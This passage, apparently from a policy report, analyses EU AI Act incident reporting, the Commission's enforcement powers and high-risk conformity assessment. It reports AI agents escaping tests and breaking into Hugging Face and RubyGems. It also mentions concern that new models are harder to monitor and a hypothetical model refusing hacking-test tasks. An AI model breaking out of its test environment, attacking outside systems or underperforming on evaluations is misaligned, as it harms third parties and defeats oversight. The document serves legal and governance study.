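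Other lawyers consider the Hugging Face incident reportable, including Bastians and Herbosch (2026), who warn in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that future incidents may not be. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues more broadly that the Act may cover models never released to the public.

The case for reportability is stronger because more than one model took part. Axios reported that OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", which suggests that Sol had already been released. If Sol was on the EU market in July, OpenAI had the duties in Article 55 as its provider. Article 2(8) exempts only testing before release, so it would not cover a later test of Sol. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, but that would not make Sol a different model under the Commission's guidelines.

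The guidelines could also extend the duty to report to some unreleased versions. Suppose A launches its model in June 2027 and tests an improved version in September. If both come from the same pre-training run, the Commission would treat them as one model that is already on the market. A could reply that the new version is not on the market. If A trained a completely new model in 2028 and it escaped during its first test, the Commission could not argue that the model was already on the market. The duty to report would then be weakest for the newest model, whose behaviour A understands least.

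Under Article 52, the duty to notify the Commission of a large model often falls due before training ends, so Article 2(8) cannot remove every duty for unreleased models. But the legislators wrote that early trigger into Article 52 expressly and put nothing similar into Article 55(1)(c), which could mean that the duty to report serious incidents does not apply before release.

The Hugging Face incident was probably reportable if Sol was on the EU market and the damage met the definition. If an incident involves only a new, unreleased model, the stronger reading is that the exemption applies. OpenAI did report the incident, but this is weak evidence that the law required it to, because a company can report as a precaution without conceding that it had to.

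### What would settle the matter

Küsters asks the Commission and the AI Office to clarify how providers should report serious incidents that occur in tests before release. He suggests using the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism.

Guidance from the Commission would be the quickest option. It could state that the Commission considers a break-in by a model to be a serious incident above a certain level of damage, and that the exemption does not cover harm outside the provider's own test environment. It could also explain how the rules apply if a released and an unreleased model take part in the same incident. Most companies would probably follow such guidance, since reporting costs little compared with a legal dispute. But a court could find that the Commission had gone beyond the text of the Act.

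A revised Code could spell out the duty for testing, since signatories can promise more than the law requires, but it would not cover companies that refuse to sign.

An amendment would give the firmest answer. Legislators would have to add serious cybersecurity breaches to Article 3(49) and state in Article 55 that the duty to report also covers models under development if they cause harm outside the provider's own systems. The rest of the exemption could stay, so laboratories would not need to report ordinary experiments. Such a change is unlikely to come quickly, since even the AI Omnibus, which had a fixed deadline, took eight months from proposal to law.

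Other industries already deal with incidents during testing. Küsters points out that independent air accident investigators examine test flights as well as commercial ones. In the United States, the White House's AI task force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents with their models. According to Hoefer, federal agencies also published voluntary practices for incidents during training.

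### How to design a reporting system

A clearer duty would bring in more reports, but their value depends on what happens to them afterwards. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine safety-critical industries in the United States, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. They identify seven choices that anyone designing a system has to make. Applied to advanced models in the EU, their framework gives this picture:

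| Design choice | EU rules for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|
| Goal: learning or accountability | Mainly accountability |
| Who reports to whom | The provider reports to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Type of incident | Safety and fundamental rights, plus security under the Code |
| How far the danger has gone | Only incidents that caused harm |
| Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory |
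| Anonymity | The Office knows who is reporting, but the public does not see the report |
| What follows | The Office can investigate and order measures |

Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals call for opposite designs. People share mistakes most freely when they have nothing to fear, but accountability depends on the possibility of penalties. The rule that a report is not an admission of fault reduces this conflict but does not remove it, because the AI Office both receives the reports and proposes action against providers.

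One solution is to run separate systems. The US Federal Aviation Administration has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups, such as pilots, air traffic controllers and technicians. The EU could keep the mandatory reports and add a confidential channel for near misses, whose staff would not pass those reports on for enforcement. GovAI makes a related proposal to trial "safe harbours" that would protect companies that report early and candidly.

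GovAI also wants mandatory reports on near misses and on incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The case for reporting near misses is strong in principle because they reveal the same weaknesses as accidents without the damage. The current EU rules call for near-miss data only in connection with an incident that has already caused harm. But a model may try forbidden actions thousands of times in one series of tests, and the AI Office could not read a report on each. A workable rule would need a threshold, such as a model getting past the last barrier between the test and the outside world.

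The Act does not require an independent investigation or oblige developers to share what they learn with the industry. OpenAI let outside investigators examine the Hugging Face incident, and its own technical report is public. GovAI found that such voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons but left important questions open because their scope was limited. It recommends mandatory independent investigations for sufficiently serious cases, rules on which data developers must preserve, and checks on whether developers have made the repairs they promised.

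Another weakness of the EU system is that it relies on the provider, which may be the last to notice an incident. Wei and Heim recommend collecting reports from many sources. They give the example of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States, an estimated 91% of which are reported to the authorities. Most reports come through one main system, but at least ten others contribute, sometimes adding details about collisions the authorities already know about.

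For AI, those other sources would include the victims and independent researchers, who revealed the RubyGems incident. But a victim often cannot tell whose model is involved. Hugging Face established from more than 17,000 recorded events that an autonomous agent had broken in, but it did not know which model was behind the attack until OpenAI came forward. GovAI therefore recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer.

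## Information requests, model evaluations, orders and fines

Until August 2026 the AI Office had to rely on what providers filed or volunteered. Since then the Commission has been able to demand information about a general-purpose model, test the model, order changes and impose fines. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes requests, evaluations and orders as powers designed to escalate in sequence:

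| Step | When the Commission can take it | What the provider can do | What the provider risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | It needs documents or answers to assess compliance | Ask for more time | A fine for not complying, or for a false, incomplete or misleading answer |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | The information is insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk | Object to an outside expert who is not independent | A fine for refusing access |
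| Structured dialogue | Before it asks for access or orders a measure | Explain its safeguards and offer commitments | No separate fine for declining |
| Binding commitments (Article 93) | The provider offers to reduce a systemic risk | Choose what to offer | A reopened case if it breaks them |
| Order (Article 93) | The provider is not complying, or the model poses a serious systemic risk | Give its views first, unless the matter is urgent | A fine for disobeying |
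| Fine (Article 101) | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently | Answer the preliminary findings, see the file and go to court | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission can skip steps. For example, it can evaluate a model because of a suspected systemic risk without first requesting information.

The Act left much of the procedure to later legislation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission gets access to models and decides on fines. These rules entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, eight days after the Commission's powers took effect.

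### Requests for information

Suppose company A's Model Report of June 2027 puts its model in tier 1 for cyber offence because the model broke into only one of ten test networks. The AI Office suspects the model refused several tasks. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask for the documentation A must keep and anything else it needs to assess compliance, such as the complete test logs. In its request, the Commission must give the legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the possible fines.

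If A needs longer, it can ask for an extension before the deadline passes, and the Commission will consider whether the delay would harm the investigation. A's lawyers can answer on its behalf, but A remains responsible for any mistakes. In competition cases, the EU courts have held that the Commission can demand facts and documents but cannot force a company to admit an infringement. The same limit probably applies to requests under the AI Act.

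It is less clear what happens if A does not answer at all. EU competition law distinguishes a simple request, which a company may ignore, from a request by decision, which it must answer. A false answer to either can bring a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* makes no such distinction and allows a fine for failing to comply with any request under Article 91. Yet Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled its first letters "Simple request for information". Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also describes two stages. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

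The Commission therefore seems to be following the older model. A provider would still be unwise to count on a second letter, because Article 101 does not guarantee one.

### Evaluating the model

If A's logs are incomplete, the AI Office can repeat the hacking test itself after consulting the AI Board. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel.

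To get access, the Commission adopts a decision that specifies the technical means, the conditions and the deadline. The simplest means is the interface that A's customers use, which may be enough to repeat the hacking test if A switches off the filters that block dangerous requests. For other purposes, the Commission can ask for the source code, the model's parameters, the infrastructure the model runs on, or the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it is running. An evaluator with the parameters could train the model to stop refusing requests and then measure what it can do. The Commission can ask for as much access as A's own employees have, or more, if the purpose of the evaluation justifies it.

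A must not attach restrictions that materially hinder the work. If A allowed only a few hundred queries a day, a two-day test could take months, so the decision can also set minimum speeds.

The Commission can require A to stop recording what the evaluators do, as far as this is necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. If A saw the test questions, it could train its next model on them. But without these records, A could not check how outsiders had used its most valuable asset, and security staff normally depend on such records to detect theft. Providers will probably contest this power if the Commission combines it with access to the parameters.

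Outside experts can carry out the evaluation. The Commission can appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly, choose people from a standing list, or use a procurement procedure. To check an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management and staff, and any contracts with the provider being evaluated or another provider during at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban would exclude many of the people who know how to test the most advanced models, and Christoph says there are already very few qualified evaluators.

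A provider can object in writing to an expert. The Commission has grounds to end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria.

### Structured dialogue and commitments

The AI Office can invite A to a structured dialogue about A's internal tests and safeguards before requesting access to A's model or ordering a measure. The invitation also restarts the time limit for fines.

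In a dialogue about a possible order, A can offer commitments, such as using its tier 2 safeguards immediately, reserving the model's hacking abilities for vetted customers and repeating the test on twenty harder networks. The Commission can make these commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with competition law, where companies can settle an investigation without a formal finding that they broke the law.

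A settlement suits both sides because the Office gets changes within weeks, while the model is still in use, and A avoids a public finding against it. But nobody decides what the law required, so a competitor with an equally weak test learns little from the case. Christoph also warns that if the first dialogues end in vague assurances, providers will conclude that the Office wants to avoid confrontation.

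The Commission can reopen a closed fine case if the provider breaks its commitments or gave misleading information, or if the model's risks change significantly.

### Orders to change or withdraw a model

Under Article 93, the Commission can order a provider to comply with its obligations, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can order the provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about that risk. A restriction might limit the model to certain customers. A withdrawal would stop the provider from supplying the model in the EU, while a recall would also cover copies that customers already have.

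If A runs the model on its own servers, it can comply with a withdrawal order within hours. Company B would then lose the model behind its recruitment tool, although B had done nothing wrong. If A has published the model's parameters, it can stop distributing them but cannot retrieve the copies others have downloaded, so an order after release may achieve very little.

Before the Commission issues an order, A normally has at least ten working days to give its views. The Commission must state its reasons for the order. A can challenge the order in the EU courts but has to obey it in the meantime unless the court suspends it.

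In urgent cases, the European Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine. It can do this if there is a risk of serious damage, for example to health, and a first look at the evidence indicates an infringement. The measures can include keeping a model off the market. This comes close to a power to stop a launch, although models otherwise need no approval before launch.

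The legal basis for interim measures looks vulnerable. The Digital Services Act expressly provides for them, but the AI Act's articles on model providers do not mention them. A provider could argue that the Commission had given itself a new power in rules that should only cover procedure.

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But if a provider refused access to a model still in training, a court might have to decide whether the exemption for research and development applied.

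### Fines

Article 101 lists four grounds for a fine: breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer a request for information properly, disobeying an order, and refusing access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is the same for all four. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for failing to provide information or access, but the amended text contains no such lower maximum.

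The ceiling is €15 million for providers with a worldwide turnover of up to €500 million, and 3% of turnover for larger ones. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €300 million. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million could in theory have to pay €15 million, three quarters of a year's revenue. The Commission would have to justify that amount, because a fine must be proportionate to the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. The Commission must also take into account any commitments the provider has made, including those in the Code of Practice.

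Christoph calculates that the maximum fine of 3% would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. That percentage is lower than the maximum under the Digital Services Act (6%) or the EU's data protection law (4%).

Article 101 also mentions "periodic penalty payments", which under other EU laws grow each day that a company fails to comply. It sets no rate for these payments and no rule on when the Commission can impose them. The Commission may find it difficult to use them without a clearer legal basis.

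A case that ends in a fine goes through these stages:

1. The Commission opens proceedings.
2. It sends the provider its preliminary findings.
3. The provider gets at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting evidence.
4. On request, the provider gets the documents that the findings mention, with trade secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers and experts can usually read the rest of the file in full, but not the Commission's internal papers.
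5. The Commission imposes a fine or closes the case.
6. If the provider appeals, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Three weeks is short for a dispute about thousands of pages of test logs, although the Commission can allow more time. The rules on the file also affect companies not under investigation. If a competitor voluntarily gives the Commission documents for the case against A, it is taken to agree that A's outside lawyers may see them.

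The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the breach or, if the breach continues, from the day it ends. Each formal step, such as another request for information, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. Suppose a provider gives a misleading answer on 1 September 2027. If the Commission takes no further formal step, it can fine the provider until September 2032. If it sends another request in September 2030, it has until September 2035. The latest possible date is September 2037, plus any time a court spends reviewing one of the Commission's decisions.

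### The first requests

The AI Office first used these powers in late August 2026, and published accounts give several dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests |
| 26 August | The press reports the requests, and a Commission spokesman confirms them |
| 1 September | Further press reports quote a written statement by Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen |
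| 9 October | Virkkunen says in an interview that OpenAI and Anthropic have received requests |
| 14 October | Virkkunen describes the requests in a speech in Dublin |
| November | A newsletter reports further questions to the two companies |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal investigations are in preparation |

The dates are compatible. Mätzler gives the day the Commission sent the requests. Two days later, Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers that week, and *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) carried the spokesman's confirmation. The September date comes from later coverage such as *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (Boursorama, 2026), in which Virkkunen said the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply.

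The requests had two strands. The first went to providers of some of the most advanced models. According to Euractiv, the Commission asked how they protect their models and buildings so that no person or AI can steal a model. It also asked how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen listed the same three subjects (security, external evaluation and monitoring) in Dublin. She told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

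In the second strand, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. These developers had not published the compulsory summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Some reports, including Borak's, say the Commission asked all of these companies about both safety and training. Euractiv's account is more detailed and fits better with Mätzler, who writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The number of companies in the first strand is not public.

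The copyright rules should be easier to enforce than the security rules. Anyone can check whether a company has published the required summary of its training content, and the Commission can prove that one is missing without access to the model. To judge whether a company's security is adequate, the AI Office has to understand internal systems that only the company can describe.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic received theirs

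In August Virkkunen said the safety requests did not cover every provider because the Commission had been in close dialogue with some for months. OpenAI and Anthropic fit that description. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported on 31 July that the Commission was talking to both companies about the break-ins by their models.

Virkkunen then named OpenAI and Anthropic in an interview with the German news agency dpa, which Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) carried on 9 October. Several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Inside IT links Virkkunen's statement to the earlier announcement about more than 30 companies, so OpenAI and Anthropic may have been among them from the beginning.

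A later, separate request is more likely. Stanciuc says the AI Office sent its requests to the two companies in October. The Office had first found the documents they volunteered insufficient, which would explain why the formal letters came later. This reading is consistent with the early reports that the Office wrote mainly to companies outside the informal dialogue.

The Commission's questions have since become more specific. Uuk writes that it is asking about the incidents and the companies' responses, and also about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. That concern applies beyond the two companies, because the safety case for many models relies partly on people being able to read the model's reasoning.

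### A request is not yet a formal case

Legally, a case that can end in a fine begins only when the Commission opens proceedings, and as of early December it had not announced any. Some reports do not distinguish these letters from a formal investigation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), for example, says that the EU "is investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic, which is fair in everyday language because the Commission is gathering evidence about particular events.

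The Commission does not have to suspect a breach before it sends a request, and a company that receives one has no right to see the file until the preliminary findings. But a misleading answer can itself lead to a fine. Even if the Commission could not fine OpenAI for what happened in July, before its powers took effect, it could fine the company for a misleading answer in October.

Formal proceedings might concern risk assessment rather than the duty to report incidents. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the events could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This approach would avoid the dispute over whether the incidents were serious enough to report, but the companies would still be likely to rely first on the exemption for research.

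Any fine would probably take years. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened cases against X and other platforms within months but imposed no fines in the first year. It opened the X case in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. Most AI models are obsolete within two years, so early commitments or interim measures may matter more for safety than the eventual fine.

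### Complaints and tips from outside

The AI Office does not have to rely only on its own requests. The European Commission has set up three channels, and promises to treat what it receives through them as confidential:

| Channel | Who can use it | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint Tool | Any person or organisation | Breaches by providers of AI systems that the Office supervises |
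| Whistleblower Tool | People who work with providers of models or systems | Possible breaches of the Act |
| Channel for downstream providers | Companies that build systems on someone else's model | Breaches by the provider of that model |

A job applicant can therefore use the Complaint Tool to report a recruitment system that A built on its own model. If B made the system, the complaint should normally go to a national authority. The tool does not cover breaches of a company's duties as a model provider. An independent researcher who discovers that A's model has attacked a website can write to the Office, but there is no dedicated channel for such reports.

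Whistleblowers may be the most valuable source, because they can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports. An engineer might know, for example, that A ran the hacking test three times and reported only the most favourable result. The Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive, which prohibits retaliation, to people who report breaches of the Act. That protection may do little for an engineer in California whose employer has no staff in Europe.

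If A does not provide the information B needs about the model, B can use the third channel, a complaint under Article 89. The complaint must describe the facts and explain which rules B thinks A has broken. If the Commission opens proceedings because of the complaint, it must hear B's views before closing them without a fine. But B has no right to make the Commission open a case, and B may hesitate to complain about a supplier it cannot easily replace. Even if the Office keeps B's name secret, A may guess who complained.

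### Staff and technical capacity

The 36 people Stan reported in July work in the unit that evaluates models. After the news about Mythos, a member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce the rules. Virkkunen replied that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The two counts of the unit probably differ because they were made on different dates or in different ways.

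Most of the Office's 140 staff do not supervise advanced models, since it also has units for subjects such as robotics and health. Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. That is about four times the size of the safety unit, but the actual gap is somewhat smaller because lawyers and copyright specialists in another unit also work on the model rules.

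Other duties and the need for specialists strain a unit of 36 people more than the amount of reading does. If 30 models each needed two reports a year, there would be fewer than two reports per person. But the same people also have to follow up incidents, meet providers, design tests and prepare evidence that will stand up in court. Only a handful of them may be able to judge a biological weapons test, and a few simultaneous cases would occupy all of those specialists.

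Outside help can fill part of the gap. The Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, as Lead Scientific Adviser to support model testing and other work. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, model monitoring and self-improving AI systems, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. Virkkunen also mentioned support from ENISA in her reply. These advisers can judge evidence and run tests, but the Commission's staff still have to decide whether to open a case and defend the decision in court.

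In an open letter that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and other organisations call on EU leaders to use the full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify what providers declare, such as the computing power they used and their test results. The second demand seems more urgent, because an office that cannot repeat a provider's tests can still fine the provider for a missing document, but will struggle to prove that a complete and well-written Model Report is wrong.

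## How a high-risk system is assessed before sale

Company A must give the AI Office a report on its model by the day of launch. Company B, which sells a recruitment tool built on that model, must do more before launch but sends the authorities less. It must decide whether its tool is high-risk, meet legal requirements, write a technical file, complete a conformity assessment, sign a declaration and register the tool in an EU database.

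In this section's examples, systems launch after the high-risk rules start to apply, which is December 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2028 for regulated products.

### Deciding whether the system is high-risk

Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is a product that one of the EU safety laws in Annex I requires an outside body to assess, or a safety component of such a product. The AI Omnibus added that an outside assessment does not count if its only purpose is unrelated to health and safety, such as preventing radio interference.

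A system is also high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Under employment, it lists systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates", which describes B's tool. The tool's intended purpose depends on B's advertising as well as its instructions and technical file, so B cannot avoid the high-risk category by calling the tool a filing aid in the manual while advertising it as a ranking tool.

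Article 6(3) exempts a system in these areas if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. The system must do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs into a single format;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a letter to applicants;
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, for example that one recruiter rejects far more people than colleagues do, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
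- prepare for an assessment, for example by translating applications.

But a system that profiles people is always high-risk. EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their performance at work. B's tool scores applicants on how well they are likely to do a job, so B can't use the exemption, even if a recruiter makes every final decision.

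A provider that relies on the exemption must write down its reasoning before launch, show it to national authorities on request and register the system. The European Parliament and Council deleted two entries from the registration form, the summary of why the system is not high-risk and the list of countries where it is on sale. The public will see which of the four conditions a provider relies on, but not its reasons.

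The legislators say the shorter form is more proportionate for systems that pose little risk. It seems to spare providers little work, since they have to write the full reasoning anyway and could summarise it in a few sentences. Without the summary, researchers will find it harder to spot a weak argument, and an authority has to request the file before it can judge the reasoning.

The European Commission had until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on classifying AI systems as high-risk. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, interpret the main concepts and give practical examples. According to Secure Privacy, a software vendor, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. The European Commission (2026) also plans guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems.

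Like the guidelines on models, these do not bind providers, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them. If B disagrees with the Commission about a borderline tool, it should therefore record its reasons in detail before launch.

### The requirements

Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements for the system itself. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives their amended wording. For B they amount to this:

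| Requirement | What B has to do |
|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Data (Article 10) | Use relevant, sufficiently representative data with as few errors as possible, and check the data for bias |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Write a file that demonstrates compliance before launch, and keep it up to date |
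| Records (Article 12) | Build the tool so that it logs relevant events automatically |
| Instructions (Article 13) | Tell employers clearly what the tool is for, how accurate it is and what risks it has |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Enable recruiters to understand, override and stop the tool, and to resist trusting it too much |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Reach an appropriate level of each, and state the tool's accuracy in the instructions |

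Article 8 also requires B to take account of the tool's purpose and the state of the art. But the Act does not specify how accurate a recruitment tool must be or how much its results may differ between groups, so B has to define its own measures and thresholds before testing.

Suppose B decides that the tool may shortlist equally qualified men and women at rates no more than two percentage points apart. In the test, it shortlists 48% of the men and 45% of the women. The tool fails, and B has to improve it rather than raise the limit. However, Article 9 would have allowed B to choose a limit of five points at the start, as long as B could defend that figure as appropriate. Harmonised standards should eventually give providers less room to choose their own limits.

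To test for ethnic bias, B may need sensitive data that EU law normally protects from such use. Article 4a, which the AI Omnibus inserted, allows B to process these data for this purpose if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. B must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

The data requirement is harder to apply to A's model, which B did not train. B can describe and check the applications it used to adapt and test the tool, but it probably knows little about the text A used to train its model. The Act does not specify how far B must trace that text. In practice B will have to rely on what A discloses under their written agreement and on tests of the finished tool.

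### The quality management system and the technical file

B also needs a quality management system, a set of written procedures for developing and maintaining its products reliably. Article 17 lists thirteen subjects the system must cover, including design, testing, data management, incident reporting and the responsibilities of managers and staff. The procedures apply across the company, so B can reuse most of them if it launches a second high-risk tool.

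A smaller company can have simpler procedures if they still ensure compliance. Originally, only microenterprises could use a simplified version of some parts. The AI Omnibus extended this option to all small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked enterprises, and the Commission must explain in guidelines which parts they can simplify.

The technical file concerns one system. Annex IV requires it to contain, where applicable:

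- the system's purpose, versions, hardware and user interface;
- how the provider developed it, including any pre-trained models from other companies, the main design choices and the trade-offs between requirements;
- where the data came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them;
- the testing procedures, with logs and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed;
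- the accuracy for particular groups and the foreseeable unintended outcomes;
- the risk management system, cybersecurity measures and human oversight;
- the harmonised standards used or, if there are none, a detailed description of the alternative solutions;
- the plan for monitoring the system after sale.

The signed test reports make it harder for B to invent a favourable account later. If the tool turns out to disadvantage older applicants, an authority can see whether B tested for this, what it found and who approved the result. Companies up to the size of a "small mid-cap", the category just above medium-sized, can use a simplified documentation form, which the Commission must provide and notified bodies must accept.

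### Who carries out the assessment

The provider then has to demonstrate that the system meets the requirements. Article 43 determines the procedure:

| System | Procedure | Assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III use other than biometrics | Internal control under Annex VI | The provider |
| Biometric system that follows harmonised standards in full | Internal control, or Annex VII if the provider prefers | The provider or a notified body |
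| Other biometric system | Annex VII | A notified body |
| Product in Section A of Annex I, such as a medical device | The procedure in the product law, extended to the AI requirements | Usually a notified body |

If suitable standards are not available, the Commission can adopt "common specifications", which can take the place of harmonised standards. The table excludes products covered by Section B of Annex I, such as cars, aircraft and now machinery, because sectoral laws will set out the AI requirements for them.

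### Internal control: the recruitment tool

B's tool falls under employment, so B follows Annex VI. It has to make three checks:

1. Does its quality management system meet Article 17?
2. Does the technical file show that the tool meets the requirements?
3. Do the actual development process and the plan for monitoring after sale match the file?

For the second check, B might go through the requirements one by one and note the evidence for each. If the file describes a test on 10,000 applications but the logs contain only 6,000, B has to resolve the discrepancy before signing anything.

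B's own developers can carry out the checks, since Annex VI does not require an independent reviewer. The annex also sets no minimum time for the checks, and B does not send the file to an authority for approval. By contrast, the voluntary Code of Practice normally requires outside evaluators for the most advanced models.

### A notified body: the face-search system

Company E sells software that searches recorded video for people whose faces are in a database. This is remote biometric identification, the first use on the Annex III list. Unlocking a phone with face recognition is not on the list, because it only confirms that a person is who they claim to be.

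E can assess its own software only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications to all the requirements. If the standards do not yet exist when E launches, or E follows only part of them, a notified body must assess the software. If the Commission has published a standard with a restriction, E needs the notified body only for the restricted part.

Under Annex VII, the assessment proceeds as follows:

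1. E applies to one notified body, submits the technical file and the documents on its quality management system, and declares that it has not made the same application elsewhere.
2. The notified body decides whether the quality management system meets Article 17.
3. It examines the technical file. Where necessary, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, which can be remote.
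4. It can ask for more evidence or tests. If E's tests do not satisfy it, it carries out its own.
5. It can examine the trained model and its parameters if every other reasonable method has proved insufficient.
6. It issues a certificate or refuses one with detailed reasons.

Suppose E tested the software mainly on well-lit portraits, although its customers will use it on night-time footage. The notified body can require tests on realistic footage, with separate error rates for people of different ages and skin colours. If the system fails because its training data is unsuitable, E must retrain it before applying again.

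The fifth step could be difficult if E builds its software on another company's model, because E cannot hand over parameters it does not have. It would be sensible for E to agree on the notified body's access in its contract with the supplier, since it might otherwise discover the problem only during the assessment.

The certificate identifies the system and gives the conclusions of the examination and any conditions. It lasts up to four years for Annex III systems and up to five for Annex I systems, and the notified body can extend it after a reassessment. During that time the notified body periodically audits E's quality management system and can test the software again. If the software no longer meets the requirements and E does not correct it in time, the notified body must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate. E can appeal that decision.

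A notified body must also inform the others when it refuses a certificate, so a provider cannot hide the refusal if it then applies to a more lenient body.

If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the software, E cannot choose its assessor for an assessment under Annex VII. The market surveillance authority, usually the data protection authority, acts as the notified body. But as Article 43 is worded, once the standards are complete and E has applied them in full, it could choose internal control instead, even for software it sells to the police.

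An authority can also allow E's software into use for a limited period while the assessment continues, if there are exceptional reasons such as public security and the authority concludes that the software meets the requirements. In urgent cases the police can start using the software before getting permission, but they must request it without undue delay. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and discard the results.

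### A medical device: software that reads scans

Company F develops software that looks for tumours on CT scans. The software is itself a medical device, and EU law requires a notified body to assess most diagnostic software of this kind. It therefore meets both conditions for a high-risk product. An AI feature that only helps hospital staff book scans would normally not qualify, because its failure would not endanger anyone.

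F follows the procedure in the medical devices law, and the notified body checks the AI requirements at the same time. F can write one technical file for both laws, add the AI procedures to its existing quality management system and sign one declaration. For example, the notified body would examine how often the software misses tumours, as it would for any diagnostic device, and also whether F's training data included enough scans from women or from older machines.

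The powers to see data, request tests and, as a last resort, examine the model also apply here. The European Parliament and Council did not extend the rules on a separate AI certificate to these products, so F should need only the usual certificate for its device.

Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards. A manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can do this only if it also follows standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. The option is of little use until a full set of these exists.

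F does not yet know exactly which requirements it will face. By 2 August 2027 the Commission has to identify where product laws already protect people at least as well as the AI Act, and specify which of the Act's duties can be limited in those cases. That leaves F a year before the rules apply to its software. If the Commission is late, F may prepare evidence it does not need.

A device can fall under both Annex I and Annex III. Software that decides which emergency patients a hospital treats first is on the Annex III list and may also be a medical device. The AI Omnibus makes clear that the provider of such a device follows the medical device procedure, but it does not state whether the rules apply from the earlier date for Annex III or the later one for Annex I.

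### When the Commission is responsible for the assessment

Under Article 75(1e), which the AI Omnibus added, the AI Office is responsible for any outside assessment of a high-risk system that it supervises.

The rule covers few systems, mainly biometric ones that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or that are part of a very large online platform or search engine.

Suppose A uses its model to build software that detects anger in the voices of callers to a helpline. This is emotion recognition from biometric data. If A has not applied a full set of standards, the assessment would work like this:

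1. A applies to the Commission.
2. The Commission entrusts the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf.
3. The notified body tests and assesses the system, and A pays it directly.
4. If the notified body does the work badly, the Commission can withdraw the task with immediate effect.

If another company built the same software on A's model, it would apply directly to a notified body of its choice.

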